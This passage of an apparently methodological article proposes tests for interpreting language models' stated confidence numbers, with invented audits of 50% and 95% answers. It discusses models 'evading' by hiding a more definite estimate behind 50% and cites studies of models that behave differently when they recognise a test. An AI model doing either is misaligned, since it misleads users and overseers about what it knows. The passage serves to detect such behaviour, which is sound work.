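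One method uses the probabilities that the model assigns to replies such as 88 and 92, even when it would always print 90. This requires access to token probabilities, and if the model writes numbers digit by digit, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of the digits.

A model can fit the data well and still give unreliable ranges. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) used a related method to estimate how individual words in a prompt affected the probabilities from Jev, a model that reports them to two decimal places. On simulated data that matched the method's assumptions, its ranges contained the right value 90.3% of the time. On the real task, the ranges missed the study's target of 85%, even though rounding had removed little detail. The study instead reports the limits that rounding alone implies, without assuming where the exact value lies between them, much as Manski and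 Molinari do for people's answers.

One assumption that could fail is that the size of the rounding step doesn't depend on the exact estimate. A model that writes 97 or 99 near the top of the scale but only multiples of ten in the middle would break it. The researcher could estimate separate rounding steps for the tails and the centre, as Giustinelli and colleagues do. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) makes a similar assumption to train models on rounded data. Even with that assumption, training data that contained only rounded values and thresholds left some probabilities in the tails undetermined.

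### Where the comparison with people fails

Kleinjans and van Soest could compare thousands of people with different habits, but one language model is only one respondent, so a study of six models has six respondents, however many answers it collects. By asking one model 3,000 questions, researchers can measure precisely how it answers with that prompt, but they learn little about others.

Asking for several estimates at once doesn't solve this. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) notes that five estimates in one reply depend on one another, since the model writes each one after seeing those before it. Asking in separate conversations removes this dependence, but the replies still come from the same model.

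The rule that two fine answers are enough to classify a respondent also fails on a long record. In Dai and Wang's tests, about 6% of GPT-5.2's replies, or roughly 180 of 3,136, were not multiples of five. Two such replies in the tails would class the model as rounding to the nearest 1, so its most common answer, 95, would be read as 94.5–95.5. That range is implausibly narrow for a number it gave in 42% of its replies. The mixture suits a long record better because it estimates how often the model uses each rounding step instead of looking for the finest one.

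A person's habits seem to last for years, but a model's can change with the prompt, and the evidence on how much they change is mixed. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no agreement between three ways of asking small models for their confidence. But *Look It Up* (2025) tested two similar wordings on 100 questions and found that the confidences stated under one wording correlated with those under the other at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also found stated confidence fairly robust to changes in the wording of the confidence request, with an average score of 0.91, although models with up to 32 billion parameters did worse.

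A high correlation between a model's answers under two wordings doesn't show that the rounding stays the same. If a new wording made a model write 95 wherever it had written 90, and 85 wherever it had written 80, the correlation would be perfect even though the numbers it used had all changed. The researcher should fit the mixture separately for each prompt and compare the default numbers and rounding steps. If they differ, a record from one prompt can't be used to interpret replies to another.

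The most serious difference is that a default number need not be near any belief. When a person rounds, even to the nearest 50, the answer is at most 25 points from the belief. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* notes that some small models almost always state close to the maximum confidence. If such a model writes 95 when its internal estimate is 60, rounding could not explain the reply, because 60 stays at 60 when rounded to the nearest 1, 5 or 10 and becomes 50 when rounded to the nearest 25 or 50. A range around 95 would miss the estimate even if the researcher had classified the model's rounding carefully.

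The mixture can classify such a reply as a probable default, but it can't recover the estimate from the number. A model whose estimate is too high can be wrong just as often as one that writes 95 by default, so accuracy can't distinguish the two. Only the comparison with *m_i* can help to do that.

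## A combined test with a worked example

Several tests in sequence can sort many of a model's 50s among the five readings, but no single test can. The procedure below is a proposal. Researchers have tried parts of it on models but have not validated the whole.

### The order of the tests

1. **Plot the answers.** Count how often each number appears, and remove any number that the model didn't write.
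2. **Run known-answer controls.** Mix coins, urns and invented elections in with the real questions.
3. **Change the scale.** Ask again on a scale such as 0–73, where an even chance is 36 or 37.
4. **Ask the follow-up.** Request one number if the model has a precise estimate and a range if it doesn't.
5. **Test partitions and new evidence.** Ask separately about five exclusive outcomes, then add strong evidence in each direction.
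6. **Look inside the model, where possible.** Compare the written number with the digit probabilities or a probe.
7. **Vary the audience and the stakes.** Keep the evidence the same and change who is asking or what they stand to lose.

Plotting comes first because it needs no new queries and can make further tests unnecessary. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) examined 1,500 confidence numbers recorded for GPT-oss-120B. The software had entered 980 of them as 50 because it couldn't find a number in the reply, and none of the 50s in the log came from the model itself.

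The controls come next because a model that can't handle a format will give misleading results in every later test. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) compares models' token probabilities with the true odds of dice rolls and card draws, and problems like these could serve as additional controls.

The follow-up goes first because it takes one query per forecast, while the partition and evidence tests take several. Varying the audience comes last because a model can be evading only if it has a more definite estimate than the one it reported, and the earlier tests show where to look for such an estimate.

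Each question in the partition test needs its own conversation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested three models on sets of related forecasts. When the models made each forecast in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets broke the rule of probability being tested, for almost every combination of model and rule. When the models answered a whole set in one conversation, where they could see their earlier replies, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Replies from separate conversations can still be compared because they estimate probabilities of events in the same world, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

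Incoherence is too common to be enough evidence of a default number. The test is therefore whether the model replies with exactly 50 for all five outcomes, not just whether its answers total more than 100%.

The evidence test has a similar weakness, because a model that stays at 50 may just be unable to do the calculation. Filbry and colleagues found that models without reasoning updated badly even when the prompt gave them every probability they needed, while reasoning models came close to the exact answer on the simpler problems. The researcher should use coin tosses to check whether the model can do the calculation, with the same reasoning setting as for the forecasts.

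### What each reading predicts

The table gives the expected results for a stated 50% on a yes/no forecast. It leaves out the plot, which can't sort individual answers, and the controls, which check the tests themselves.

| Reading | 0–73 scale | Follow-up | Five exclusive outcomes | Strong new evidence | Digit probabilities and probe | New audience or stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
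| Precise belief | 36 or 37 | 50, with no range | Total near 100% | Moves | Both near 50 | No change |
| Rounded belief | Near the middle, perhaps 35 | A nearby number, such as 47 | Near 100%, apart from rounding | Moves in steps | Digit average slightly off 50 | No change |
| Imprecise belief | Near the middle, but varies | A wide range around 50 | May miss 100% | Moves far | Digits spread widely | No change |
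| Evasion | Near the middle | A definite estimate, or vague again | 50 for the sensitive outcomes | Moves too little | Digits near 50, probe well away | Leaves the middle in some settings |
| Default number | 50 again, or the middle | Unrelated to the event | 50 for all five | Stays at 50 | Digits at 50, probe anywhere | No change, or a different default |

No single test reliably separates these pairs:

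- **Ignorance and evasion, seen in one setting.** A model that avoids a question may avoid the follow-up too, and give the same wide range as a model that has no idea. The researcher needs a second setting, and then outcomes to show whether the more definite number was any good.
- **Evasion and a default tied to a subject.** A new audience can change both. If the model writes 80 for every event once the sensitive detail is gone, it has probably switched from one default to another.
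- **A belief of 50 and a belief of 49 rounded to 50.** The model may round again in the follow-up. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

### An invented audit of 200 fifties

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model forecasts 1,000 yes/no events, answering exactly 50 for 200 of them and 45 and 55 for 25 each. The researcher also samples 200 forecasts with other numbers for comparison. The researcher sends each later prompt to the model three times, each in a new conversation, and counts a result only if at least two of the three replies agree.

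**Plot.** The log shows that the software supplied 10 of the 50s after failing to read a reply. That leaves 190.

**Controls.** The model gives 50 for all 20 fair coins and a wide range for 18 of 20 invented two-party elections. On the 0–73 scale, it correctly writes 58 for 17 of 20 urns with 80% red balls. It can therefore use both formats, so the researcher continues with the test.

On the 0–73 scale, 40 of the 190 forecasts are still 50, which would now mean about 68%, so they become suspected defaults. The other 150 are near the middle of the new scale.

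In the follow-up, the model gives 50 as a precise estimate in 30 of those 150 cases. In 34 it gives another number from 40 to 60, and in 60 it gives a range that includes 50. In 18 its estimate is entirely above 60 or entirely below 40, which suggests evasion. In the other 8, its replies don't agree with each other.

**Partitions and evidence.** The researcher writes five exclusive outcomes for each event, such as five bands of inflation for a question about whether inflation will exceed 3%. A forecast counts as a default if the model writes 50 for all five and stays at 50 after strong evidence in either direction. If it fails only one of these tests, it is unresolved. Of the 40 suspected defaults, 32 meet the rule. Another 10 forecasts meet it despite having passed the scale test, which suggests that for these the model habitually chooses the middle of any scale, not the numeral 50. In the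 comparison group, 10 of 200 forecasts (5%) show the same fault with their own numbers, compared with 22% of the 50s.

The digit probabilities and the probe contradict 12 of the provisional labels, so the researcher moves those forecasts to the unresolved group. The forecasts labelled as defaults keep that label, because digit probabilities can't distinguish a default from a precise belief when both may concentrate on 50.

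**Audience and stakes.** The researcher changes the user's stake in the 100 forecasts still labelled imprecise, evasive or default. Nine of the 13 suspected evasions and 5 of the 45 imprecise forecasts move away from the middle. Six defaults also change, but not in a consistent direction, so the researcher relabels them as unresolved, along with 4 suspected evasions and 2 imprecise forecasts.

| Provisional reading | After the follow-up | After partitions and evidence | After digits and probe | After audience and stakes | Final share |
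| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise belief | 30 | 22 | 19 | 19 | 10% |
| Rounded belief | 34 | 30 | 26 | 26 | 14% |
| Imprecise belief | 60 | 48 | 45 | 38 | 20% |
| Evasion | 18 | 15 | 13 | 14 | 7% |
| Default number | 40 | 42 | 42 | 36 | 19% |
| Unresolved | 8 | 33 | 45 | 57 | 30% |

When the events are over, the researcher checks the 14 evasions and finds that the more definite estimate favoured the correct outcome in 11 of them. Guessing would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so the model probably had information that its answers of 50 didn't reflect, though 14 cases is a small sample.

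Defaults make up 36 of the 190 forecasts. A Wilson interval, which suits shares from small samples, gives the sampling error:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With *p̂* = 36/190, *n* = 190 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 25%. But this calculation counts every unresolved forecast as a non-default, so the share is a minimum, like Gouret's share of uninformative 50s. The true share is 19% if none of the 57 unresolved forecasts is a default, and 49% if all of them are. With sampling error at both ends, the range is 14% to 56%. A larger sample would narrow it only a little, because most of the width comes from the unresolved forecasts.

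The interval also assumes that the tests don't mislabel anything. A researcher could check this by running the procedure on models whose 50s have a known cause. They could instruct one copy of a model to answer 50 to everything, another to round to the nearest ten, and a third to soften its forecasts whenever the user mentions money. Someone who didn't know which copy was which would then try to sort the answers by cause.

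### The same steps for a heap at 95

When a model rates its own answers, it is more useful to ask whether a rating of 95 separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model answers 1,000 quiz questions, rating 600 of its answers 95 and the rest lower.

| | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence of 95 | 510 | 90 | 85% |
| Any lower number | 240 | 160 | 60% |

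The 95 is ten points too high, but it still helps in choosing which answers to check. If all the lower numbers count as one group, the AUROC is 0.66. If both groups had been 75% right, it would have been 0.5, which is no better than chance.

The remaining steps need only small changes. The controls should include questions that nobody could answer. On the 0–73 scale, 95% becomes 69. In the partition test, the researcher asks about each answer option separately, and an answer of 95 for several of them suggests that 95 is a default. The researcher then uses the digit probabilities or a probe to try to separate the 510 right answers from the 90 wrong ones with the same number. The audience test comes last, for example with a user who claims to be an expert.

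The screen's result depends on the cutoff between low and high confidence. When Cacioli screened 33 models on MMLU questions, 24 failed with a cutoff of 50, but 28 or 29 passed with a cutoff between 90 and 95. A model can pass even when its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, as Gemma 3 12B did at 95 with an AUROC of only 0.505. To establish that a model is highly confident in nearly all its errors, the screen needs at least 35 errors if the model is confident in every one, and 139 if it is confident in 95% of them. A very accurate model may have to answer thousands of questions to make that many errors.

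### Costs and failure points

The invented audit takes 13,800 replies beyond the original forecasts:

| Part of the audit | Questions | Prompts for each | Replies, with three repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | 100 | 3 | 900 |
| Scale and follow-up | 390 | 2 | 2,340 |
| Five exclusive outcomes | 390 | 5 | 5,850 |
| New evidence, for, against and irrelevant | 390 | 3 | 3,510 |
| Audience and stakes | 100 | 4 | 1,200 |

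At one cent a reply, that would cost $138. It could cost far less. The 3,360 calls to Jev in *Beyond Calibration* cost less than eight cents in total, but Jev returns only a probability, and a long chain of reasoning costs much more. Leaving out the comparison group would save 6,000 replies, but the researcher could not then tell whether the 50s differ from other numbers. Writing the partitions and the evidence for 390 events may well cost more than the replies.

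The wording of a confidence prompt can also interfere with the task itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses a worded scale with no midpoint, only "less than even" and "better than even", which could make a model choose a side. When Cacioli gave small models a similar ten-step scale, five of the seven answered fewer than 5% of trivia questions correctly, though they had got well over half right with a numerical scale. The prompt referred to "the answer above" before the model had given one, which may explain the drop. Asking for the answer first and the confidence in a second prompt should avoid this problem.

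Changing the audience can shift a stated number for reasons unrelated to evasion. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before questions. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the token probabilities of the answers. The audience test therefore needs a version with an irrelevant sentence, and a shift should count as evidence of evasion only if it is clearly larger than the shift in that version. Small models need more repeats and more wordings because they were less steady under rewording in *Calibration Is Not Enough*.

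Models can often recognise a test, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls the blind spot of any method that relies on behaviour. It cites one study in which reasoning models behaved much the same even when they said they were being tested, and another in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. A run of questions about coins and urns looks like a test. Scattering these controls among ordinary forecasts helps, as does comparing the results with the 50s that models state in real use, but neither rules out the problem.

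Without access to a model's internals, the researcher has to skip the sixth step, and more forecasts will stay unresolved. Even access doesn't settle everything. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token probabilities on individual questions, and they warn against treating the token probabilities as the truth. In *Beyond Calibration*, the probabilities that Qwen3.8-27B stated for a claim and its negation added up to 5 points more than 100% on average, while its token probabilities for "yes" added up to 26 points less than 100%. A researcher should choose the internal measure before seeing the results, since a different one could reverse the verdict.

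### Three questions in a chat window

Someone who gets a "50%" from a chatbot can learn something by asking three more questions, each in a new chat with any memory of earlier chats turned off.

> What are the lowest and highest probabilities you would consider reasonable for [event], and what are they based on?

If the range is 30–70 and no particular facts support it, the 50 carries little information. A range of 45–55 based on a relevant record deserves more weight, if the record is real.

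> Suppose that [something that would make the event much more likely]. What would the probability of [event] be?

If the reply is still 50, the number is probably a default that the user can ignore. For a "95%" on a factual answer, a better second question is how likely a plausible rival answer is to be right. If the model also gives the rival about 95%, neither number is very informative.

The third question repeats the original but leaves out any hope, opinion or financial stake the user had mentioned, or adds one if the user hadn't mentioned any. If the reply is 80% without the stake and 50% with it, the 50% may have been an evasion. But the 80% isn't necessarily right, and replies can differ that much by chance. Asking each version two or three times will show whether the gap persists.
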